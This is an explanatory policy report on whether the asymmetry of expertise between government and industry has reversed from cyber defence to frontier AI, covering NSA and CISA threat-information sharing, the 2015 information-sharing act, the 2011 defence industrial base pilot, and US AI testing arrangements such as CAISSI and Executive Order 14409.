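# Government and industry expertise in cyber defence and frontier AI: the reversed asymmetry

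## The claim and the terms it uses

Governments and private companies both hold knowledge needed for cyber defence, which is the protection of a country's computer networks, and for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but their shares differ between the two fields. In cyber defence, the US government has held intelligence about attackers that companies lacked, and it has shared some of this through briefings and data feeds. In advanced AI, companies build the systems and know most about them, and governments learn much of what they know from tests that companies agree to let them run. This difference is the basis for the claim that the asymmetry of expertise between government and industry has reversed. If it has, ways of cooperating that developed in cyber defence may not work well for AI.

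In a simplified example of the older pattern, the National Security Agency (NSA) learns from foreign communications that hackers working for another state are inside the network of a company that makes parts for the US military. The company hasn't noticed. NSA analysts give it indicators, which are technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address that the hackers' software contacts. The company's staff search their records for that address, find the machines that have connected to it and shut the intruders out. The company could hardly have found the lead itself, because a private firm has no lawful way to tap a foreign government's communications. The NSA runs a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center for this kind of work with defence companies.

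In April 2026 a warning went the other way, from a company to the government. Anthropic, a US AI company, said its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker break in), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reports, citing a company official, that Anthropic briefed senior US officials on the model's uses in both attack and defence before anyone outside the company received it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed the briefing in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) and said the company's position was that the government has to know about such things. Both accounts come from the company, and they do not establish how much officials had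 already found out for themselves. Still, Anthropic was briefing officials on its own product, whereas the NSA's lead concerned an intruder.

### Models, tests and agencies

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Frontier models improve quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, scored 36 percent on a benchmark of PhD-level questions, and GPT-5 scored 85 percent in 2025. The figures come from *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

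A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Evaluators might ask the model to find a flaw in software and write code that exploits it, then record how often it succeeds. Safeguards may make a model refuse a task that it could perform. Developers therefore often give government evaluators a version with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), a statement from the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 the department's AI testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

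That centre has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* observed that the change removed "safety" from the name but left the work much the same. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name by 12 October. The order kept the government's existing definition of AI, according to Space.com's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026), so the new term covers the same systems as the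 old one.

CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the center's focus. Its allocation is only $10 million a year, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

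Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and has about eight times the budget. The encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* traces both bodies to the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The British one had "Safety" in its name until 2025. Egan and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic have routinely given both bodies early access to their flagship models.

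The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) came to AI from cyber defence, the older field. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, which gathers intelligence by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. It also defends national security systems, the networks that carry the government's classified and most sensitive information. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding cyber defence directives to civilian federal agencies. It also helps companies that run critical infrastructure protect themselves, but does not have the same authority over them.

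The NSA and CISA have had a formal part in AI policy since June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a classified process to measure AI models' capabilities in cyber operations. The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA's director and several White House officials. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, has only a consulting role in designing the process, through NIST.

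### Lacking information, skill or authority

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. The standard example in economics is the sale of a used car, where the seller knows the gearbox is worn and the buyer does not. Inspecting the car would help only if the buyer can recognise a worn gearbox and the seller either agrees to the inspection or is required to allow it. A government dealing with an AI developer may likewise lack the information, the skill to use it, or the authority to insist on it.

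Access remedies a lack of information, but it comes in degrees. A briefing removes only part of the asymmetry, because the agency still depends on the developer for the rest. CISA and CAISI were among the agencies that Anthropic briefed on Mythos Preview, according to Defense One (2026). On 21 April, however, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from two sources that CISA had no access to the model, although some other government agencies were already using it. CISA's officials therefore had a description but could not check it against the model or try the model on the kinds of software that banks and power plants run, which is where their responsibilities lie.

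Skill is harder to supply because a developer cannot simply hand it over. In AI testing, it includes people who know how to get the best performance out of a model, computers to run it on, and methods that have already been tried. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* judged the US government's capacity insufficient for extreme risks from frontier AI. It proposed enlarging CAISI and giving it specialised staff and its own high-security computing facilities. A law requiring every developer to give the government access to its models would not fix that shortage, and might make it worse by adding to the work.

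Authority is the power to demand information or to act on it, and an agency can have some of it without the rest. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director can label a model a covered frontier model even though the agency may have no right to see it before release. The developer cannot decline the label, and Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a policy organisation, objected that this part of the scheme "isn't voluntary at all" (Breaking Defense, 2026). But the order does not require developers to hand a model over. They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order disclaims any power to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) pointed out that regulation would have to come from Congress.

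Companies also lack authority. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model can hold the model back, but it cannot order an electricity company to repair the flaws the model has found. Egan and colleagues argue for a stronger government role partly because companies, despite their technical knowledge, have neither the incentives nor the legal authority to manage risks to national security.

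The order also shows that a government can create its own information asymmetry in a field where companies know most. The benchmarks are classified, and agencies share the resulting assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might know its model better than anyone and still not know where the government's threshold lies. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the arrangement because the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it. Liu argues that no outsider with the relevant technical expertise is in a position to catch errors.

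### Knowledge of the adversary, the system and the harm

A claim that one party is better informed should specify the subject. Three kinds of knowledge matter for the comparison between cyber defence and AI. Knowledge of the adversary means knowing who is attacking or spying, how and why. Knowledge of the system means knowing how a particular technology was developed, what it can do and how it behaves. Knowledge of the harm means knowing what it takes to cause serious damage, for example with a weapon or an attack on infrastructure.

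A result from biology illustrates the difference between knowledge of the system, the harm and the adversary. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of troubleshooting problems from advanced laboratory work, according to Egan and colleagues. The score is knowledge of the system. A company can obtain it without help from any government, but can tell little about the danger from it alone. Whether a model with that score brings a biological weapon closer depends on which steps people fail at when they try to make one. This is knowledge of the harm, and some of it is secret. Knowledge of the adversary includes whether any group is trying now and which steps it has already mastered.

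This is why a developer may ask the government for help in understanding its own product. Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to assess the nuclear risks of its models. A company's engineers may be unable to tell whether a model's answer to a question about weapon design is correct, or whether it reveals anything that a physics textbook does not.

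Either government or industry can hold any of these kinds of knowledge. In cyber defence, companies have always known their own networks better than the NSA does, and software makers have known their own code. In AI, developers learn something about adversaries by watching who misuses their products. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that people with few technical skills were using AI models in sophisticated cyberattacks. The NSA's warning to the defence company was about the adversary, while Anthropic's briefing on Mythos Preview was about the system. This leaves open whether an asymmetry has reversed between the two fields or the question has changed from one about attackers to one about products.

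One difficult case tests all these distinctions. Suppose a developer gives an agency the full weights of a frontier model (the numbers fixed in training that determine its behaviour), with the safeguards off and no limit on use, but the agency employs nobody able to draw out what the model can do. Does an information asymmetry remain?

Both parties hold the same model file, so hardly any asymmetry in access remains, but the asymmetry in knowledge is almost as large as before. A model does not come with a list of its abilities. Testers have to devise suitable tasks, phrase the instructions well, connect the model to the tools it needs, let it work for long enough and then judge the result. If the model fails, inexperienced testers cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or they tested it badly. The agency could easily conclude that a dangerous model is harmless, which is arguably worse than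 having no model and being aware of its own ignorance.

So the agency mainly lacks skill, and the usual remedies for a lack of information would do little to help. If the developer sent its own test results, the agency would know more, but it would have to take the developer's word, as CISA had to after the briefing on Mythos Preview. This time, the agency would be doing so even though it had the evidence on its own computers. More authority would not help either, because the developer has already handed over everything an order could extract. The agency needs skilled staff, or help from someone independent who has them.

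The case involves a lack of information as well as a lack of skill. Even an expert agency could not learn from the weights alone which data went into training or what the developer had tried and abandoned. Skills also differ by field. An agency with good weapons scientists and no AI engineers could not draw out the model's abilities, but it could judge the danger of what the model produced once somebody else had done so.

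Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are close to a real example of this case. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and NIST announced that CAISI had completed an assessment of it. The US government needed no agreement with the developer and no legal power over it, but it did need people who could do the assessment. A government without such people could have downloaded the same file on the same day and learned little from it.

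### The argument in four steps

With these terms the claim can take the form of an argument:

1. In cyber defence, the state knew what companies needed to know.
2. In frontier AI, companies know what the state needs to know.
3. The voluntary partnership in cyber defence relied on the state's having the knowledge that companies needed.
4. A voluntary partnership for frontier AI that copies the one in cyber defence therefore needs changing.

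The step from the premises to the conclusion depends on the motives of whoever holds the knowledge, because in a voluntary scheme they decide what to share. In cyber defence, the holder was largely a government with a duty to protect the country, and the company receiving a warning usually wanted it. In frontier AI, the holder is a company, and being open about a dangerous model may lead to delay, bad publicity or regulation. The contrast is imperfect, because a warning can reveal how an intelligence agency got its information, which gives the agency its own reason to stay silent.

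Egan and colleagues come close to this argument when they call AI risk a public problem in private hands. They say government has the mandate to protect national security, while the private sector has the technical expertise. They contrast AI with nuclear technology, where government laboratories led, and with the early internet, which came out of work funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The four-step version of the argument also compares AI with cyber defence, which adds a premise about why an earlier partnership worked.

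Every step of the claim is open to dispute. In the simplified case, the state knew what companies needed in cyber defence, but private security firms also watch attackers. The NSA lists both commercial data and intelligence leads among its means of finding adversaries. The disagreement is over how much the state's secret sources added to what the market already supplied.

Whether companies have the knowledge the state needs about frontier AI depends on what the state needs it for. The developer is the obvious party to ask what an unreleased model can do, but assessing how much danger follows draws on the government's own expertise in nuclear, biological and cyber threats. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, argued in July 2025 that federal agencies were well placed to test for such dangers because they already employed the specialists.

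The premise about what the cyber partnership relied on is the hardest of the four to check, because it is a claim about causes. One reading is that companies took part because the government knew something they did not. Another is that both sides wanted intruders out of the network, whoever noticed them first. The NSA's center says that it and industry share threat information with each other, which the second reading explains more easily. On that reading, a change in who holds the knowledge need not undermine cooperation, provided that the two sides also have a shared interest in the case of AI.

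People who accept the premises still disagree about what should change. An article in Just Security on Mythos described letting companies choose their own safeguards as ad hoc and unlikely to produce consistent safeguards that outsiders can verify. The Trump administration kept its June 2026 order voluntary, and its September pact with the leading companies rests on what the president called "tremendous self-policing". Egan and colleagues take a position between these two. They judged in late 2025 that the voluntary arrangements had worked so far, though unevenly across companies, and warned that poorly targeted regulation could hold American firms back while leaving foreign rivals unrestricted. But they wanted the White House to prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

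## How the state learns of cyber threats and tells companies

The argument starts from the claim that in cyber defence the state knew what companies needed to know. The main reason to believe this is that signals intelligence can reach parts of an attack that happen nowhere near the victim. Long before a break-in, the attackers pick the target, rent servers, register internet addresses and write or buy the malicious software. They talk to one another, and if they work for a state they report to somebody. The victim's security staff can observe none of this. They see only the last stage, such as when a strange email arrives or a machine starts sending files abroad at night, and they may well miss that too.

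An agency that intercepts foreign communications can detect the earlier stages of a hacking operation. It might read a list of targets before the hackers have worked through it, notice that one server is collecting files from six companies, none of which knows the other five are affected, or learn what the hackers want the files for. But it does not see the companies' own networks. NSA (2021) quoted Morgan Adamski, then chief of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, as saying, "We only see part of the picture." She added that the agency had some information from signals intelligence, while its partners had the activity on their networks.

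### From an intercepted message to an indicator

The simplified case of the NSA and the parts maker left out most of the steps between the interception and the warning. Suppose the NSA reads a message in which one hacker gives another a server's address and mentions that files from "the turbine people" will arrive there.

Analysts first check who is writing, whether the address has turned up before and which manufacturer the hackers might mean. The address may belong to a commercial hosting company that keeps hundreds of innocent websites on the same machine, in which case a warning to block it would also cut off access to those sites. If the checks go well, the analysts produce a classified report containing an address, a probable attacker and a probable victim.

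Warning a company can expose the source of the intelligence. If the turbine maker blocks the address that afternoon, the hackers lose a server, which is cheap to replace. But if they guess why they lost it, they will change how they communicate, and the NSA will lose everything it would have read next month. The agency that collected the intelligence therefore keeps control of it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Justice set out the rules in *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016). The originating agency decides on classification, has its own procedure for release requests and may mark a report "originator controlled", so that recipients need its permission to pass the report on. A Homeland Security official who thinks every power company in the country should have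 the address must ask the originating agency first.

The originating agency can either release a version with the secret part removed or keep the item classified and show it only to people with security clearances. For the first option, the 2016 procedures encourage agencies to downgrade or sanitise reports, or to use a "tearline", a passage worded so that it can go to readers who may not see the rest. In this case the tearline might include the address but omit the message, its date and the names of the hackers.

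A Treasury Department office takes intelligence on threats to the financial sector and, once the department's intelligence staff have verified it, rewrites it at an unclassified level and shares it with banks. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) describes this work in a review by the internal watchdogs of seven federal bodies, covering 2023 and 2024.

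Federal agencies must also check an indicator for personal information before they share it. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires them to remove anything that they know identifies a particular person and that is not directly related to the threat, either by reading the indicator or by using software that strips such details. If the hackers' message named an engineer whose files they had copied, the agency would probably have to remove her name.

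Delivery can be the quickest part. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing system sends indicators from a government server straight to the security equipment of participating organisations, without anyone having to read them. An unclassified indicator in this system may come from a secret operation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Agencies also use email, written reports, websites and meetings.

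The turbine maker's staff can now block the address and, like the parts maker's, search their records for machines that have contacted it. The search matters more if the hackers have been inside for months, but it works only if the company has kept its records that long. If the staff find a match, they still have to work out how the hackers got in and what they took. The law does not require them to act on an indicator.

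Every stage before delivery takes time, and hackers can rent another server in minutes. An address that was correct when the NSA read the message may be useless, or in use by someone innocent, by the time the originating agency approves its release. Context disappears too. The analysts knew that the hackers worked for a foreign state and had mentioned a turbine company, but the company may receive the address in a feed with thousands of others and no sign that this one concerns it. Its staff would then have little reason to look at it before the rest.

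Inspectors general have repeatedly reported such obstacles. C4ISRNET's *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (2019) described a joint review that found sharing had improved over two years but was still hindered by classification levels. CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds* reported that a later review, of 2021 and 2022, again found progress, along with policy and technical barriers to rapid sharing. In the 2025 report, the inspectors general listed barriers again but judged that agencies' sharing of indicators was timely and adequate, except at the Commerce Department, which shared them only when required. These findings are compatible because the inspectors were checking whether agencies had carried out the law, and an agency could do that and still deliver an address after the hackers had stopped using it.

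### Briefings, clearances and warnings to victims

When an agency can't remove the classified details from a report, it can clear someone at the company to see them. The Defense Department has shared classified and unclassified threat information with its contractors since 2007, through a voluntary programme that became permanent in 2013. Participants also get malware analysis and help after an attack. The Department of Homeland Security had a similar scheme for companies in general. Those that signed a cooperative research agreement could nominate staff for clearances and might gain access to the watch floor of the department's cyber operations centre. The 2016 procedures list both schemes, along with briefings that a multi-agency task force on cyber investigations held as needed for cleared company representatives.

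A briefing can give the cleared employee context that a feed loses, such as who the hackers are and what they want. But she may struggle to use this information at work, because most of her colleagues have no clearance and the company's ordinary computers are not approved for secrets. For example, she could know that an address is hostile and have no permitted way to enter it in the company's firewall.

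Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a Homeland Security programme, offered a way round that problem. The department drew indicators from sensitive and classified information held across the government and gave them to approved commercial providers, which used them to protect their customers. A 2011 pilot with defence contractors had tested the idea. In February 2013 Executive Order 13636 expanded the programme to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include energy, water and banking. By 2016 the approved providers could serve any public or private organisation based in the US.

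This arrangement let a customer benefit from a classified indicator without employing anyone with a clearance, but the customer might never learn why its provider had blocked a connection or which state was behind it. The government also learned little. According to the 2016 procedures, it did not monitor private networks under the programme, and providers did not report directly to it on what they detected. They could pass on limited, anonymised information if the customer agreed. An analyst who had supplied a good indicator might therefore never learn that it had worked.

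Executive Order 13636 also committed the government to producing timely unclassified reports that identify a specific target of a cyber threat. This policy underlies much victim notification, in which an agency contacts a company that it has reason to think hackers are targeting or have already breached. The FBI could also share classified information. It visited known or potential victims, gave their staff temporary clearances and showed them the specific secrets and indicators they needed to stop an attack in progress. The agents often added a background briefing to convey how serious the threat was.

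A visit like this would be the best outcome for the turbine maker, because it would get the address and the reason for the warning together. But agents can visit only so many companies, and they have to know which ones, when "the turbine people" could be any of several firms. For wider threats, the FBI has other products, including Private Industry Notifications, which carry information that agencies have cleared for release. If there is an imminent threat to life, or if the defence of the homeland requires it, the head of an agency may disclose classified information to people not normally eligible to receive it.

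### The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

In December 2020 the NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in a business park outside the agency's fence. The agency had long dealt with the outside world as little as it could, and the location was partly meant to change that. In its first year the center concentrated on defence companies that support cryptography, weapons and space programmes, and nuclear command and control, and on those companies' main service providers. It had fewer than 10 partners at the start and more than 100 by December 2021. By then the NSA had also counted thousands of exchanges between the center's analysts and industry about known foreign hackers.

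One of the center's first services dealt with the delivery problem much as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services did. When someone opens a website, their computer looks up the site's name in the domain name system to find its numerical address. The NSA's service checks these lookups and blocks those that lead to malicious sites, so the contractor's staff don't have to receive and load a list of bad addresses themselves. By the end of 2021 it covered 40 contractors and had processed more than 3.8 billion lookups. The agency claimed to have blocked over 6.5 million malicious domains, some of which Russian hackers had used to trick people into giving up their passwords. It is unclear from that figure how many of those domains the contractors' existing security products would have blocked anyway.

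The NSA shared knowledge of companies' own systems as well as of their adversaries. In 2021 it gave Microsoft details of five critical vulnerabilities it had found in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, so that the company could repair them.

By February 2025 the center was offering four free services to any company with a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information. The NSA listed the protected lookups, threat intelligence, a scan of the company's internet-facing equipment for weak points, and automated penetration testing, in which software tries to break into the company's internal network and then recommends fixes. The last two don't obviously need a spy agency, since a private security firm can also scan a network. Threat intelligence draws on what the NSA intercepts, but the center relied on companies for some of the information. Kristina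 Walter, the center's chief, said the NSA had learned over five years that industry was as important to its understanding of threats as other government agencies were.

### What the 2015 information-sharing act protects

A company that finds hackers in its network has reasons to keep quiet about it. Customers might sue if it hands over records that mention them. Competitors that share information might face antitrust claims, and anything the government receives might reach a regulator or a journalist. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove these worries. The act, usually abbreviated CISA 2015, is separate from the agency CISA, which Congress created three years later.

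The 2015 information-sharing act lets a company monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and other organisations' systems with their written consent. It also lets companies share threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a software patch or a filtering rule, with one another and with the government. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that follows the act's rules. The act also gives companies an antitrust exemption and shields what they share from federal and state disclosure laws. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) notes that sharing does not forfeit legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications out of court, and that the government may make only limited use of the information for regulatory enforcement.

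To get this protection, a company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat and use an approved route if it shares with the government. The liability section of the statute names only monitoring and the sharing or receipt of information, although the Congressional Research Service also lists "implementing protective actions" among the activities shielded from lawsuits. WilmerHale reads the statute as giving no such shield for operating defensive measures. A company that blocks the wrong address and cuts off somebody's business would need another legal defence.

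Under the act, the government and companies can share information with each other, and companies can share it among themselves without the government's involvement. Agencies must have procedures for sharing classified indicators with cleared recipients, and declassified and unclassified ones more widely. Automated Indicator Sharing mainly carries indicators from government agencies, but it also accepts them from companies. A company can also report by hand or have an industry group submit information on its behalf. Sharing is voluntary for companies, which can receive indicators without contributing any. The U.S. Code bars agencies from using the act to demand information, make their own warnings conditional on receiving it, or tie federal contracts to sharing.

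In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring certain operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. Operators file these reports after an incident, whereas an indicator shared under the 2015 act may arrive in time to prevent one.

The design of the act complicates the first premise of the reversal argument. The state could know much more than companies about the adversary and still depend on them to find out which systems the adversary had reached. If the state had already known what companies needed to know, a law to speed up its warnings would have been enough, but Congress put much more effort into getting information from companies. The Congressional Research Service warns that without this information the government might return to its position before the act, "not knowing the extent of current cyber threats". Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry coalition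 for the security of industrial control systems, made a related point after attacks on water systems in several states in July 2026. She said company reports let the government recognise a campaign that spans several industries, and let CISA and the FBI warn the next victims before the hackers reach them.

### The act's lapses and its status in late 2026

The act had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025 after efforts to renew it failed. Companies could still share information with the government but could no longer rely on the act's protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed to sunset*. Congress revived the act that autumn through a temporary spending law that ran to 30 January 2026. It lapsed again briefly in early 2026, and another spending law extended it to 30 September, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends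 cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The current extension is part of a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

At the start of December 2026 the act was in force, but only until 11 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that another stopgap appeared inevitable, though party leaders had not agreed on one. The House of Representatives has passed a version of the annual defence policy bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, a vote to open debate on its own version failed in July, and debate had not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The defence bill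 was still pending on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

Members of both parties support a long renewal of the information-sharing act. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is largely angry at CISA for trying to influence what platforms removed during the Biden administration. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the act. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Peters, who sponsored two bills to extend the act to 2035, is retiring.

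Sharing has continued throughout. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have put off organisations that were considering joining. This is one person's impression, and his members were already committed to sharing, so it is weak evidence about the companies that stayed away. He was more definite that CISA was issuing fewer alerts than a year earlier, and he attributed this to cuts in staff and money, which renewing the act would not reverse.

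Daniel would renew the act as it stands for a few years and use the time to adapt it to AI. He thinks its definitions could already cover much of what AI requires, but he would like them to mention distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. The act already matters to one AI programme, the Treasury Department's new Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which brings companies and agencies together to find and repair software vulnerabilities quickly. In a July letter to House leaders, several industry associations said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the act's protections. If those protections lapse, companies may have to consult their lawyers before reporting a vulnerability to the clearinghouse.

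## How much state intelligence added to what companies knew

Shared intelligence helps a company only if it tells the company something new. The most direct public test of whether it did was the Defense Industrial Base Cyber Pilot of 2011, a 90-day trial in which the Pentagon used NSA data to protect the networks of large military contractors. A senior official who described the results during the trial gave a very different impression from the university researchers who assessed them afterwards.

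### The 2011 pilot

The NSA supplied signatures, indicators that identify malicious code by a distinctive pattern. The contractors' internet carriers, AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink, did most of the filtering. According to ExecutiveGov, they checked incoming email against the signatures and quarantined any message that matched. They also redirected traffic bound for malicious sites. Nextgov's *NSA partners with ISPs to prevent cyberattacks on defense companies* (2011) reported that officials stressed at the launch that the government would not monitor the contractors' networks directly.

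That launch report counted 15 contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The Pentagon said there were about 20 that August, and Reuters reported 17 the following January. Companies may have joined or left, or officials may have been rounding.

On 16 August 2011, about halfway through the pilot, William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, said it had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions and "shown us hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen". Miles, in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, also reported that the Pentagon was worried because intruders had taken terabytes of data from defence companies' networks over the previous decade, including material on aircraft avionics and satellite communications. Lynn called intelligence the pilot's "special sauce" and hoped to extend the method to power and transport companies.

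The Defense Department had also commissioned a study from Carnegie Mellon University. It gave the study to Congress in January 2012 but did not publish it, so the findings reached the public through a Washington Post report. Other outlets summarised that report, so their accounts do not independently confirm one another.

The figures were much less favourable than Lynn's. The trial found 52 cases of malicious activity, but only two, about 4 percent, were detected using NSA data that the companies did not already have. The signatures were "stale when deployed" in the early stages, according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, and in many cases they stopped only what the companies could have stopped themselves. But the researchers thought the pilot had proved that carriers could be trusted with classified data, and that it particularly helped companies with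 less mature defences.

### Hundreds of intrusions or two incidents

Lynn's figure, in the hundreds, covered only the first half of the trial, whereas the researchers' figure of 52 covered all of it. Either one of the figures is wrong or they measure different things.

Suppose hackers send the same infected message to 200 employees of one contractor, and the carrier's filter stops every copy. An official could fairly count 200 attempted intrusions, while a researcher would probably record one incident. If the contractor's own security software already recognised the code, the NSA added nothing, because the message would have failed anyway. Outsiders cannot check whether such differences in counting explain the gap, since the Pentagon published neither the study nor the records behind Lynn's claim.

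The researchers' figure better measures what state intelligence added, because it leaves out what the companies already had, but it is still weak. It rests on only two incidents, and one more would have raised the share from 4 to 6 percent. It also gives every incident equal weight, although one of the two might have been an attempt to steal aircraft designs, which no other defence would have stopped, and it leaves out attacks that nobody detected.

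The figure was probably also lower because the pilot tested state intelligence on some of the companies least likely to need it. In May 2011, Lockheed Martin said it had detected and thwarted "a significant and tenacious attack" on its network. A company able to do that has its own analysts, and it may have kept signatures from earlier attacks by the same hackers. For a parts maker with two IT staff, nearly everything in the NSA's feed would be new.

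The NSA later paid more attention to weaker companies. Its 2020 trial of protected website lookups was meant to test a security model for small and medium-sized contractors, according to FCW's *NSA launches pilot program to secure defense contractors* (2020). But a small company's lack of knowledge doesn't prove that it needs a spy agency, because it might learn much of the same from a commercial security firm, if it could afford one.

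Responding to the study, Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief cyber official, told Reuters that the pilot had largely succeeded despite legal, technical and policy challenges, and that the study's lessons would help improve it. "We don't say it's perfect or it's bulletproof," he said. He called the pilot one additional tool for managing risk, and said that most other public-private partnerships in cybersecurity did not add much value. Defense Daily reported that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, argued that the defence industry benefited because companies do not always see attempted attacks against them.

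James Langevin, a Democratic congressman who had co-founded a cybersecurity caucus, said in Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* that defences based on signatures would never be enough on their own. A signature can only catch code that somebody has seen before, so a better supply of signatures would not have helped against a new attack.

### What the later programmes delivered

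The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over dealings with the carriers in January 2012, and the pilot grew into Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which passed classified indicators to approved providers. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) reports that 40 organisations were participating by May 2014, but that only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors were receiving the service that March. Two commercial providers were in operation.

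Each provider received 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One provider told the inspector general that some were redundant and that most were unclassified and available from other sources. That is one company's opinion, but the department could not rebut it because its analysts had no way to check whether an indicator was accurate or unique to the programme.

The programme shared 13,163 classified indicators in 2020 but only 2,315 in 2023, and CISA shut it down that December. The agency had concluded that the technology and staff time needed to use classified indicators, the method the pilot had tried, outweighed any assumed successes, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The underlying intelligence may still have had value, because CISA's analysts can also remove the secrets from a classified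 indicator and release the rest through Automated Indicator Sharing.

That feed costs CISA about $1 million a month to run. It has been unstable, according to the inspector general's figures, which include defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
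| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had shared about nine million items, stopped contributing. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 was largely due to one private cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the one for federal agencies. The 10.3 million is the sum of the separate collections, so an item in both the open and federal collections probably counts twice.

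A feed that had depended on a federal agency came to depend on a company. By 2024 the government was mostly passing on what the private sector had found, at least by volume.

The volume of sharing is a poor measure of its value, however. When the inspector general reviewed the feed for 2019 and 2020, CISA could not substantiate its claim that sharing had grown by 162 percent in a year. *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) reports participants' complaints that most indicators lacked enough context to act on. Some indicators turned out to be harmless, so a company that trusted the feed could block legitimate traffic. An earlier review (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2020) had attributed the poor quality partly to how few participants contributed.

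Participants interviewed for the 2025 review were more positive and said the feed helped protect their systems. But the inspector general had asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 responded, all from the private sector. The others may have had a less favourable view, or may have been too busy to reply. CISA acknowledged that users had trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their industry.

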